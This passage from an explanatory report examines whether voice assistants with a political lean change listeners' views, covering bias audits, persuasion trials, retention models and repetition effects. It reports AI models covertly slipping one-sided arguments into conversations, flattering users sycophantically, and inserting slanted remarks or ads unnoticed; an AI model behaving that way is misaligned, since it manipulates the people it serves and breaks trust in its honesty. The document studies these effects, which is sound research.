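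Repeating a question adds less information than asking a new one. If auditors ask each question ten times and the scores for the same question have a correlation of 0.5, they need about 5.5 times as many answers as they would if they asked each question once, or roughly 860 questions asked ten times each. This calculation assumes the two versions are separate samples, so auditors would need somewhat fewer answers if they asked both versions the same questions.

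### What the published audits found

Much of an assistant's ordinary speech looks like persuasion if the definition is broad enough. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) based opening questions on 40 popular posts from four Reddit forums, which covered politics, marketing, mental health and simple explanations. An AI model played the user in 15 styles, such as argumentative or anecdotal. Five models each played the assistant, with and without an instruction to be persuasive, producing 6,000 simulated conversations in total.

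When the models were not told to persuade, 7,654 of their 7,657 replies contained at least one persuasive technique from a list of 40, compared with 63% of 372 popular human comments on the same posts. Logical appeals appeared in 69% of the replies and framing, meaning a choice of emphasis that favours one reading, in 34%. When the researchers told the models to persuade, framing rose by 18 percentage points, and the share of replies that encouraged the user to reflect fell to under 4%.

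The near-100% figure is less alarming than it sounds because the researchers counted giving reasons as a technique, along with encouraging someone who is depressed, so even a balanced answer about tax could qualify. They did not record which side an answer favoured or test real users or speech, and they caution that a message isn't necessarily persuasive because it contains a technique. Still, the rise in framing under instruction is a useful clue for auditors who suspect that a provider has told its assistant to promote something.

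The laboratories' own tests measure political bias more directly. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. An AI grader checked the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to answer without good reason. On a scale from 0 (unbiased) to 1 (very biased), the older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and GPT-5 scored about 30% lower than its predecessors. Charged questions produced more bias than neutral ones, and charged liberal questions produced more than charged conservative ones. OpenAI tested only text and excluded answers that rely on web search, which is a serious gap for an assistant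 that reads out the news.

OpenAI also applied the method to real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all answers, including recipes and computer code, showed signs of political bias. If about 6% of the answers touched on politics or social issues, as in the Claude conversations, the rate among political answers would be under 0.2%. At that rate, the listener in the worked example would hear about one biased answer every eight years instead of 36 a year. OpenAI's grader might miss a slight lean that runs through thousands of answers, but the gap is so large that the worked example's assumed rate of one half now seems to describe an assistant that someone has slanted on purpose or one that has gone badly wrong.

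*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a test in which models responded to 1,350 matched pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as requests for essays in favour of each party's health policy. The main score is the share of pairs in which both sides got equally good help. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic also measured how often models refused requests and how often they acknowledged opposing views. The test covers mainly US politics, looks at one reply at a time and gives every topic equal weight, regardless of how often people raise it.

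Grok's 96% doesn't necessarily contradict the New York Times findings, because the two tests measured different things, several months apart. Anthropic measured whether a model helps both sides equally when asked. The Times measured how Grok answers political questions. A model could write excellent speeches for both parties and still tell everyone who asks that one party is right. The Times test is more relevant to a kitchen speaker, since few people use one to write persuasive essays.

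Anthropic has repeated its test on newer models. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported 98.3% for Mythos 5.1, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, both without a system prompt. Leaving out the prompt isolates the effect of training. The improvement came from requests for humorous political stories and for arguments to convince the user, which are not typical requests to a voice assistant in a kitchen.

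Alexa+ uses Anthropic's models among others, but these scores don't show how it answers. Anthropic says that businesses building on Claude needn't follow its standards on even-handedness and can configure Claude to reflect their own values, so Alexa+ would have to be tested separately.

Outside testers have been much harsher. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok and found that answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time. But that figure combines all three kinds of failure, so an answer with a wrong polling date or a weak source counts even if it favours neither side.

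### How audits go wrong

Personal memory is a growing problem because an assistant that remembers past conversations may answer a long-standing user differently from an auditor with a new account. Auditors can check for this by asking the same questions from a new account and from accounts with months of history, ideally belonging to volunteers with different politics. If the answers differ by account, a single average across accounts is misleading.

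The auditor's identity may also affect the answers. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six models on 587 political questions, with and without an opening line in which the user claimed to be, for example, a progressive Democrat, a conservative Republican or an academic studying AI. The paper argues that audits partly measure how models adapt to whoever seems to be asking. A question that sounds like a survey may therefore get a different answer from the one a family would hear at home.

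AI graders make mistakes too. When Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade some of its results, GPT-5 agreed with the original grader on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% agreement among human raters. The two graders differed most on Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. High agreement is only partly reassuring, because two models that learned from similar text may make the same mistakes. Another check is to swap the party names in a set of answers and grade them again. A fair grader's scores should reverse direction, so if they don't, the grader is biased.

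Better graders won't settle what counts as neutral. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) combines four different measures for this reason, and concedes that critics can accuse any method of biased calibration. For example, Grok once said that right-wing violence in America tends to be more deadly, which several studies support, and Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media". An auditor who wants equal treatment of both sides might mark that answer as leaning left, while one who wants answers to follow the evidence would not.

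Auditors can publish their scoring rules and have raters from both parties score the same answers, which at least shows where the raters disagree. Comparing versions of an assistant also avoids some of the dispute over what counts as neutral. People who disagree about that can still agree that an assistant has moved to the right since March, provided the questions and scoring rules stayed the same.

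### Why a lean doesn't show that listeners change

An audit measures what an assistant says, which people can ignore, disagree with or never hear. Velez and colleagues deliberately gave their chatbot a lean that any competent audit would have caught, but attitudes moved by only 0.034 SD. The lean was also uneven. Participants whose chatbot argued for universal basic income had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, compared with 1.8 for those whose chatbot argued against it. Velez and colleagues explain that arguments in favour were easier to bring up naturally, and that arguments against often began by conceding the policy's benefits.

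Alexa's answers about Harris are an extreme case of answers that strongly favour one side but reach few users. Before the video, people asked Alexa for reasons to vote for her only about five times a day across all users. The video and its imitators then drew millions of views, which means far more people heard the slanted answer on social media than from their own speakers. Many of them took it as evidence against Amazon rather than as a reason to vote for Harris.

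An audit that finds no bias in an assistant's answers doesn't rule out influence. In one trial of spoken dialogue, a model shifted people's opinions without being instructed to persuade them. A balanced answer might do the same if it gives a listener the first good argument they have heard for the other side.

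## How far a single exchange or remark moves people

Nobody has measured how much a single slanted remark from a voice assistant moves people who half-hear it while cooking. Researchers have measured much stronger exposures, in which people gave a chatbot their full attention for about ten minutes. A passing remark presumably has a much smaller effect. Studies of weaker influences, such as a suggested sentence or a recommended film, help to estimate how much smaller.

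### Open argument in text

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The model argued for an assigned position, and participants rated their agreement with it out of 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, agreement rose by 9.4 points in the average condition.

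Some participants read a 200-word argument instead of having a conversation. GPT-4o's conversations moved people 2.9 points (41%) more than its written message did, which implies that the message moved them about 7 points. A one-way message therefore had most of the effect of a conversation, at least on people who read it.

The researchers also varied how the models argued. Models told to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, and models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Across strategies, each extra factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 points of additional persuasion. This is a correlation, because the researchers did not randomly assign the number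 of claims, and conversations with more claims may differ in other ways.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation more directly by having AI compete with people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Participants weren't told whether they were chatting with a person or an AI. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved them, compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

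| Persuader | Average shift (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a typical reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned fell nearly twice as far as their ratings of how much they enjoyed the chat. Slowing the AI down changed more than the number of claims, so the test doesn't fully isolate their effect, but the quantity of information is the best-supported explanation for the AI's advantage.

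The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could barely tell when a persuader was making things up. This is a concern for drivers, who can't check a claim while driving. But when Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use fabricated information in the 2025 experiments, it became no more persuasive. False claims seem to be a by-product of making many claims quickly.

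If AI persuades people mainly through the information it gives them, an ambient assistant is at a disadvantage. A spoken answer in a kitchen might contain one or two claims about a political issue, compared with 37 in a 14-minute text conversation.

### A ten-minute spoken conversation

Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, ran a similar experiment using spoken conversation. They asked 616 UK adults to rate, at the start and end, whether feminism had not gone far enough (0) or had gone too far (10). Between the two ratings, 452 of them talked to GPT-4o for an average of just over ten minutes. They could interrupt it, and its replies were no longer than about 90 words.

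The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. For two of the groups, the system prompt told the model which side it supported and asked it to maintain that stance "if tenable", but not to persuade anyone. For the third, the prompt named the topic but gave no stance. The control group recorded a short statement of their views without talking to an AI. This group mattered because its average answer moved 0.22 points towards "not far enough", apparently just from thinking about the question.

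| Model's stance | Shift compared with control, on the 11-point scale | 95% confidence interval | Size in SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not far enough | -0.96 | -1.29 to -0.64 | 0.36 |
| Too far | +0.38 | 0.14 to 0.62 | 0.14 |
| None given | -0.37 | -0.66 to -0.09 | 0.14 |

Negative numbers are shifts towards "not far enough". The estimates apply to someone who started in the middle of the scale. The last column divides them by the standard deviation of opinions before the conversation (about 2.7 points). The largest shift, 0.36 SD, happens to equal the effect of the single overt conversation about universal basic income.

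The result for the model with no stance is the most relevant to ambient assistants, because few people ask a kitchen speaker to argue a case. Nobody told this model to favour a side, yet one conversation moved people by about 0.14 SD in one direction. The model's training may have made it favour one side. It may also be that there are fewer good arguments that feminism has gone too far than good arguments against that view, or that participants felt they ought to sound supportive of equality. Frantzi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate these explanations. The true effect could be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.24 SD.

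The model argued much better for one side than the other. According to an AI judge, whose coding the researchers checked against their own, when the model's stance was "not far enough", it introduced new evidence in 98% of conversations and addressed people's own reasons in 85%. When its stance was "too far", it changed the subject to avoid arguments in 55% of conversations and addressed the reasons of only a quarter of the people who disagreed with it. A company that instructs an assistant to promote a view may therefore get weak results if the view conflicts with the model's training.

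Sycophancy, meaning excessive praise or softened disagreement, made no measurable difference to how far people's opinions moved. The judge found it in 87% to 98% of conversations, depending on the group. People in those conversations felt that the AI agreed with them more and rated it as more persuasive. The evidence is fairly weak, because only about 40 conversations lacked sycophancy and the researchers didn't assign it at random. The data are still consistent with an effect of half a point in either direction.

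Participants were also poor judges of how much the model had persuaded them. They rated it about equally persuasive whatever its stance, although the actual shifts in their views differed a lot. Asking people would therefore be a poor way to find out whether their smart speaker has influenced them.

The trial covered one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired, and measured opinions straight after the conversation. Its participants had also agreed to discuss feminism for ten minutes, which is far more exposure than a passenger gets from overhearing two sentences about it on the way to work.

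### Whether a voice persuades better than text

Frantzi and colleagues had no group that typed, so their trial shows that spoken AI can change opinions but not whether speech works better than text. There is little other evidence on voice. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) included 24 people who spoke to a persuasive model and heard its replies. Their opinions moved more than a control group's, but they could also read a transcript during the conversation.

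A human-sounding voice might win more trust than text on a screen, but speech is slow. At 150 words a minute, a 294-word reply takes about two minutes to say, and a listener can't skim it or go back to a difficult sentence. The spoken conversations about feminism averaged about 1,310 words, including the participants' words, while the AI that competed with the debaters wrote roughly 1,900 words per conversation, not counting the participants' words. If the quantity of information matters as much as it seems to, a voice assistant should be somewhat less persuasive per minute than a chatbot.

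Research on human speakers doesn't suggest that speaking a message makes it much more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a study that found political messages only slightly more persuasive on video than in text. They still list the effect of speech as an open question, since rapport may matter more when people can hear each other.

The kind of voice may matter too. The New Jersey Institute of Technology (NJIT) describes an experiment in which 401 people heard a voice assistant give false information about COVID-19 vaccines. Some participants got a random voice, some chose from five, and others got a random voice that they believed matched their personality. Of the 108 unvaccinated participants, 41 then said they would get vaccinated, although the misinformation discouraged it. Most of those 41 had heard a voice with a personality similar to their own.

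S. Shyam Sundar, one of the researchers, suggests that people listen more carefully to a voice like their own and so notice when it is trying to persuade them. The team had expected the opposite result and wants the study repeated before anyone acts on it. The result also needs a comparison with unvaccinated people who heard accurate answers, because some might have changed their minds anyway. For now, this result is a reason not to assume that a more likeable voice is more persuasive.

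### Suggestions whose slant people do not notice

Some of the best evidence on unnoticed influence comes from writing assistants. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested text favouring one side. The suggestions changed what people wrote and the opinions they reported in a survey afterwards.

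Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, extended this to several issues in two experiments with 2,582 people. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Attitudes again moved towards the AI's position, and most participants were unaware of the bias. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at about half a point on a five-point scale, even for people who didn't accept the suggested text. If that summary is right, a few biased suggestions shifted attitudes about as much as the overt conversation about basic income did.

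Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that telling people about the autocomplete's bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift in their opinions. A disclosure in a voice assistant's settings might not do much either, though nobody has tested that with speech.

The half-point figure probably doesn't apply to a kitchen speaker. The researchers think the suggestions worked partly because people wrote the biased view themselves, and expressing a view can change what a person thinks. In line with this, Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions had a stronger effect than ready-made arguments. Someone who overhears a remark writes nothing, so the effect of ready-made arguments is the closer comparison.

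The writers were also paying attention. Someone writing about the death penalty is thinking about the subject, even if they don't notice that every suggestion favours one side. By contrast, a listener may miss an unobtrusive remark altogether.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) found that participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. A voice assistant could have the same effect by leaving out one side's reasons, even on a listener who judges the remaining reasons sensibly.

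### Advertisements and the top recommendation

The University of Michigan Alumni Association's *You Probably Wouldn't Notice If an AI Chatbot Slipped Ads* (2026) raises a similar concern about advertising inside chatbot answers. But people can fail to notice an advert without being persuaded by it. A brand name in the middle of a recipe might avoid the suspicion that an obvious advert attracts, or the cook might soon forget it. Only comparing what people buy with and without the mention can show which happens.

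*Fire TV users pick Alexa's top result 40% more often with Alexa+* (Rijo, 2026) reports Amazon's announcement that customers using its Fire TV television devices selected the assistant's top recommendation over 40% more with Alexa+ than with the old Alexa. Amazon gave no starting rate, and as Rijo points out, the size of the change depends on it. A 40% increase would raise a starting rate of 5% to 7%, or a starting rate of 50% to 70%.

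It isn't even certain that the rate went up. Amazon also said that customers talk to Alexa+ on Fire TV nearly twice as much as they did to the old version. If "over 40% more" counts selections, and searches doubled along with everything else, people would now be choosing the top result in a smaller share of searches:

1.4 ÷ 2 = 0.7, or 30% less often per search

Even a real rise in the rate might just mean that the recommendations improved. Someone who asks for a recent thriller with a female lead and gets a good one has no reason to keep looking. Amazon could separate the effects of quality and position by randomly swapping the first two suggestions for some customers. If people still favoured whichever came first, the order would be influencing them.

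Order could matter more as lists get shorter. Rijo cites research by Workflow Labs, which found that Amazon's shopping assistant replaces a results page of about 50 products with roughly five recommendations. None of this shows a lasting change in attitude, since a person can accept a film suggestion without thinking any better of the studio afterwards. But it does suggest that a spoken recommendation could affect what people do even if their opinions stay the same.

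### Whether low attention weakens persuasion or resistance

Two older theories make nearly opposite predictions about remarks that people barely notice. One is the elaboration likelihood model, which *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) describes as a "dual-process" theory in which persuasion can take two routes. On the central route, people think about the arguments and perhaps question them. On the peripheral route, they pay little attention and rely on cues such as whether the speaker sounds like an expert. The theory predicts larger and longer-lasting changes from the central route, so a half-heard remark should have a small effect that fades quickly.

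Herbert Krugman, an American advertising researcher, proposed the alternative, which he called "learning without involvement", in a 1965 article about television commercials. On this view, low attention helps the persuader because it removes resistance. Viewers don't care enough about a toothpaste advert to argue with it, so enough repetition can gradually change how they see the brand. They may not notice any change until they are standing in the shop.

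Argyle and colleagues tested one part of dual-process theory, the idea that deeper thought produces more persuasion, on about 3,700 Americans. GPT-4 argued against participants' views on immigration or on teachers' politics in the classroom, either in a single message or in a six-turn conversation meant to make people think harder. Each approach moved opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 points out of 100. The conversations were not clearly more persuasive than the single messages, which counts against the idea.

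The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues did find an advantage of about 3 points for conversation, possibly because Argyle and colleagues kept the arguments similar in every condition, while a freer conversation can keep adding new ones. If so, the advantage may come from extra information rather than deeper thought. Participants in both projects were answering a survey and presumably read what was in front of them, so neither project shows what happens when people barely listen.

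Krugman's prediction depends on attentive people resisting persuasion more than distracted people do. In the AI trials, people resisted surprisingly little. In the spoken trial, people who initially disagreed with the model moved further than others when it argued "not far enough" and when it had no stance. In the contest with human experts, 48% of the people who initially opposed the AI's position ended up supporting it. Opponents have more room to move on the scale, which explains some of this. Still, if people who listen closely resist so little, distraction can't remove much resistance.

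The vaccine experiment is the main result supporting Krugman's view, because careful listening seems to have made people reject the message. The eight-week experiment is evidence against his view, because its stealth arguments should have met little resistance but barely changed attitudes.

The dual-process theory is less good at predicting how long changes last. Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that the AI's long, fast messages gave people less chance to evaluate its claims. If so, the theory predicts that the AI's effects would fade faster than those of human persuaders. Months later, the share of the AI's effect that remained was at least as large as the share that remained of the humans' effect.

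Both theories could be partly right, because distraction can affect two different quantities:

effect of a remark = chance that the listener takes it in × effect if they do

Suppose someone takes in 90% of remarks while sitting at the table and 30% while cooking. Each remark they take in while cooking would have to be three times as persuasive for the average effect to be the same. Even if Krugman is right that people argue back less when distracted, the average effect could still be smaller. That seems more likely on present evidence, but a proper test would require playing the same spoken remarks to people randomly assigned to be attentive or distracted.

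### A working value for one passing remark

The worked example uses 0.02 SD as a reasonable, illustrative value for the effect of one leaning remark. This value was not measured, but three rough calculations give similar answers. Two of them use the spread of opinion on a 100-point scale. A fair guess for that spread is 27 points, because answers about feminism had a spread of 2.7 on a scale from 0 to 10.

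| Starting point | Calculation | Effect per remark (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra claims in a text conversation | 2 claims × 0.30 points ÷ 27 | 0.022 |
| A 200-word written argument | one tenth of 7.2 points ÷ 27 | 0.027 |
| Stealth arguments over eight weeks | 0.034 SD ÷ 2.2 conversations | 0.015 |

A passing remark counts as two factual claims in the first row and as 20 words, or a tenth of the written argument, in the second. Both estimates are based on people who were reading attentively, so they probably overstate the effect on someone who is watching the road. The third row is based on arguments that the chatbot slipped into other conversations, which is closer to how a voice assistant would make a passing remark. But each of those conversations could include several replies, and some of the effect may have worn off before the final survey.

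Dividing a large effect equally among claims is also questionable, because the first few may have more effect than later ones. Before coaching, the elite debaters made only about three checkable claims per conversation and still moved people by 8.3 points. That is nearly 3 points per claim, about nine times the figure in the first row. Some of the difference must come from other parts of a 14-minute conversation, such as answers to objections, which a dashboard remark doesn't include. For a half-heard remark, 0.02 SD is more likely to be too high than too low, so 0.002 is worth trying as well.

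An effect of 0.02 SD is about half a point on a 100-point scale. A simple experiment with two equal groups would need about 39,000 people in each to detect it reliably, though fewer if the researchers asked for people's views beforehand. That helps explain why nobody has measured the effect of a single passing remark.

If each of the 36 leaning remarks a year in the worked example moves a listener by 0.02 SD, the yearly total is 0.72 SD. At 0.002 SD per remark, it is 0.07 SD. The larger total is twice the effect of the overt conversation about basic income, which is implausible for a kitchen speaker. That total depends on every remark working as well as the first and on none of the effect fading.

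## Whether repeated small effects add up or fade

People tend to drift back towards their old views, so a fairer version of that yearly total has to reduce the effect of each remark over time while adding the effects of new ones.

### A running total that leaks

The simplest way to do this is to update the listener's shift once a week:

this week's shift = last week's shift × weekly retention + new remarks × effect per remark

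In symbols:

S(t) = r × S(t − 1) + n × e

S(t) is the distance, in standard deviations, between the listener's attitude in week t and what it would have been without the leaning remarks. Weekly retention, r, is the share of a shift that remains after a week. The listener hears n leaning remarks a week, each with an effect of e.

In the worked example, n is 0.7 and e is 0.02, so each week adds 0.014 SD. The shift after one week is 0.014. After two weeks it is 0.014 × (1 + r), and after three it is 0.014 × (1 + r + r²). Carrying on like this for t weeks gives:

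S(t) = n × e × (1 − rᵗ) ÷ (1 − r)

If r is below 1, rᵗ shrinks towards zero as the weeks pass, and the shift approaches a ceiling:

ceiling = n × e ÷ (1 − r)

The accumulated effect stops growing when the amount that fades each week equals the amount that week's new remarks add.

Suppose 40% of an effect remains after a month, or about 4.35 weeks. Weekly retention is then 0.4^(1/4.35), or about 0.81, so 19% fades each week. If each week adds 0.014 SD, the total shift levels off at 0.014 ÷ 0.19, or about 0.07 SD, which would move the middle person in a line of 100 up by about three places. The shift reaches four fifths of that limit in eight weeks, and the second year adds practically nothing. If the persuasion stopped, the shift would halve in a little over three weeks.

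If the effects never faded, the total would grow in a straight line to 0.73 SD after one year and 3.6 SD after five. A shift of 3.6 SD would move someone from the middle of the population past more than 99.9% of it, which is implausible.

The ceiling is proportional to both the dose and the effect per remark. If each remark has an effect of 0.002 SD, the ceiling is only 0.007 SD. For the assistant that makes a daily news comment on the issue, with 4.2 leaning remarks a week, the ceiling is 0.44 SD. That is larger than the effect of the single overt conversation about basic income, which is a good reason to doubt that the two-hundredth remark works as well as the first.

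### How much of a change of mind lasts

Few researchers have checked how long an AI's influence lasts. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most experiments are one-off, such as asking people to rate a single message. The 40% above comes from one of the exceptions, a 2025 study in which Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o. In one set of conversations, 36% of the immediate effect remained, and in another, 42%.

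Velez and colleagues got a similar result in a side test before their main experiment. They paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised it or gave a balanced view. The praise moved attitudes by 0.168 SD, and three weeks later the difference was still 0.101 SD (60% of the original), which implies a weekly retention of 0.84.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) found that people's belief in conspiracy theories was still lower two months after they talked with a chatbot.

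Smaller studies also find that part of the effect lasts, but they don't show precisely how much. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), people talked to a model that favoured either following moral rules or producing the best consequences. Two weeks later, the shift had partly faded among people who talked to the rule-following model, but they remained above where they started. The other group's shift did not fade significantly, though with only about 60 people in each group, the study could easily have missed some fading.

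A University of Waterloo thesis, *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), followed people for 18 weeks after they discussed legal kidney markets or free trade with a GPT-3.5 chatbot that used four kinds of argument. At seven weeks, only stories still had a detectable effect, but at 18 weeks the change was still detectable across all four kinds combined. Each group alone was probably too small to show a weak effect. People who remembered the conversation vividly had changed their attitudes more, but remembering the argument accurately made no difference. If lasting change depends on vividness, the effects of half-heard remarks should fade sooner.

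The longest follow-up comes from the contest between AI and human experts. Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 participants for their views again five to ten months later (median ten). The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), about 14% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

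Changes in behaviour did not last as well. In a separate test, the AI persuaded people to give an extra 21 pence of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave them another £1 and could no longer detect any effect on their donations.

The 14% fits the model poorly. If 60% of what remains disappears every month, only 1% of an effect is left after five months and 0.01% after ten. Fading must therefore slow down. A crude fix is to split each effect into a part that fades by 60% a month and a part that never fades. This fits the three follow-ups reasonably well if the lasting part is a tenth of the initial effect.

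| Follow-up | Share of effect left | Prediction if everything fades | Prediction if a tenth never fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks (Velez and colleagues) | 60% | 53% | 58% |
| One month (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) | 36% to 42% | 40% | 46% |
| Median ten months (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | 14% | 0.01% | 10% |

### The part that never fades

With a permanent share, the listener's shift has two pieces. The fading piece levels off within a few months, as before. The permanent piece grows by the same amount every week for as long as the remarks continue:

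shift = permanent share × total without fading + (1 − permanent share) × total with fading

If a tenth of each effect is permanent, the shift after one year is 0.1 × 0.73 + 0.9 × 0.07, or about 0.14 SD. After five years it is 0.1 × 3.64 + 0.9 × 0.07, or about 0.43 SD. Five years of remarks would move the middle person in the line of 100 up by about 17 places, slightly more than one overt conversation does on the day it happens. Nearly all the growth after the first few months comes from the permanent tenth.

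This table shows how much depends on that share. The 3% and 26% rows roughly match the ends of the confidence interval from the ten-month follow-up.

| Share that never fades | After one year (SD) | After five years (SD) | After five years at 0.002 SD per remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.007 |
| 3% | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| 14% | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
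| 26% | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| All of it | 0.73 | 3.64 | 0.36 |

Whether slow drift matters depends on the share of each small effect that never fades. If that share is zero, someone who has used a slanted assistant for five years will be no further from their old view than someone who has used one for a few months. If it is a tenth or more, the effect keeps growing over the years, and an eight-week trial would miss most of the eventual effect.

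An effect that looks permanent at ten months could be fading slowly. If the tenth that seems to last halved every year, the five-year shift would be 0.17 SD instead of 0.43. No follow-up of an AI conversation has run long enough to show whether the effect lasts or slowly fades.

These retention figures all come from people who were paying attention, so they may be too high for half-heard remarks, whose effects should fade quickly under the elaboration likelihood model. If only 20% of a passing remark's effect survived a month, and none of it was permanent, the ceiling would drop from 0.07 to about 0.045 SD.

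### A check against eight weeks of use

The stealth experiment on basic income is a rough test of the model. If each of the roughly 2.2 stealth conversations per person counts as one remark worth 0.02 SD, the model predicts a final shift of 0.024 SD with 40% monthly retention and 0.044 SD with no fading. The measured shift of 0.034 SD falls between the two, and its confidence interval is too wide to distinguish between them.

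Velez and colleagues also asked one question about basic income every week. The weekly differences between the groups ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD, with no sign of growth. But each estimate could easily be off by 0.03 or 0.04 SD in either direction, so the survey could not have detected growth as slow as the model predicts.

The timing of related conversations is a better clue. The stealth assignment moved attitudes by 0.099 SD among people who had a conversation that gave the chatbot an opening within 24 hours of the final survey, and by 0.059 SD among those who had one within the last seven days. This pattern is consistent with rapid early fading, but the evidence is weak because Velez and colleagues chose these groups after the fact, and people who discuss the economy the day before a survey may differ from everyone else.

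If effects do fade at the 40% monthly rate, the earlier estimate of 0.015 SD per stealth conversation is too low. Allowing for the fading raises it to nearly 0.03 SD but lowers the estimated combined effect of a year of remarks.

### What hearing something again does

In the model, every remark has the same small effect, but repetition has effects of its own. The most thoroughly measured is the illusory truth effect, in which people rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before, even without new evidence for it. In a typical experiment, participants read a list of obscure trivia and later rate the truth of a mix of old and new statements.

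*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for suspiciously large effects in small studies, it estimated the illusory truth effect at 0.37 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.30 to 0.44.

Some of their comparisons apply uncomfortably well to voice assistants. The effect was 0.30 for spoken statements and 0.38 for written ones, a difference that could be chance. It was 0.47 when people had first taken the statements in passively, as someone listening while cooking does, but only 0.10 when they had first judged whether the statements were true. The effect also appears in people aged 5 to 80, so children are presumably susceptible too.

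Rewording a statement doesn't seem to protect the listener either. Statements reworded without changing their meaning produced an effect of 0.63, compared with 0.36 for exact repeats. Only 16 of the 366 estimates involved rewording, which is too few to conclude that it has a stronger effect. But an assistant can probably still benefit from repeating a claim in different words. This effect wouldn't help an assistant that makes a new claim each time.

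The illusory truth effect also wears off. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, tested 567 people after they had read a set of trivia statements. On a seven-point scale, people rated repeated statements 0.68 points truer than new ones immediately, 0.39 after a day, 0.27 after a week and 0.14 after a month. The effect faded quickly at first and then more slowly, as in the AI trials, with about a fifth of it left after a month.

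The meta-analysis shows less fading, with an effect of 0.25 in studies that waited more than a week, but it compares different people doing different tasks. Henderson and colleagues followed the same people, which makes their curve more convincing. They also describe an older three-month experiment in which the effect for false statements was present after a week but gone at one month and at three months.

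Applying these findings to attitudes requires a further inference, because a listener might come to believe that rents fell in a city after it capped them and still oppose rent control. The effect of repetition was smaller for news headlines (0.17) than for trivia, possibly because people read news more warily. When people had some cue that a claim was false, repetition made it slightly less believable than a new claim, but simple labels marking a claim as false had no reliable effect.

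### Why the hundredth remark probably does less

Most experiments on repetition stop at two or three exposures. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, presented statements up to 27 times and asked people a week later how true the statements seemed. Belief rose with each repetition, but the second exposure added the most and each later one added less. The curve was logarithmic, so each doubling of the number of exposures added roughly the same amount.

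Suppose persuasion followed that curve in the worked example, with the first remark moving the listener by 0.02 SD and the total then growing logarithmically. Even with no fading, a year's 36 remarks would move the listener by about 0.10 SD, compared with 0.73 SD if every remark had the same effect as the first. Five years of remarks would move the listener by only 0.15 SD.

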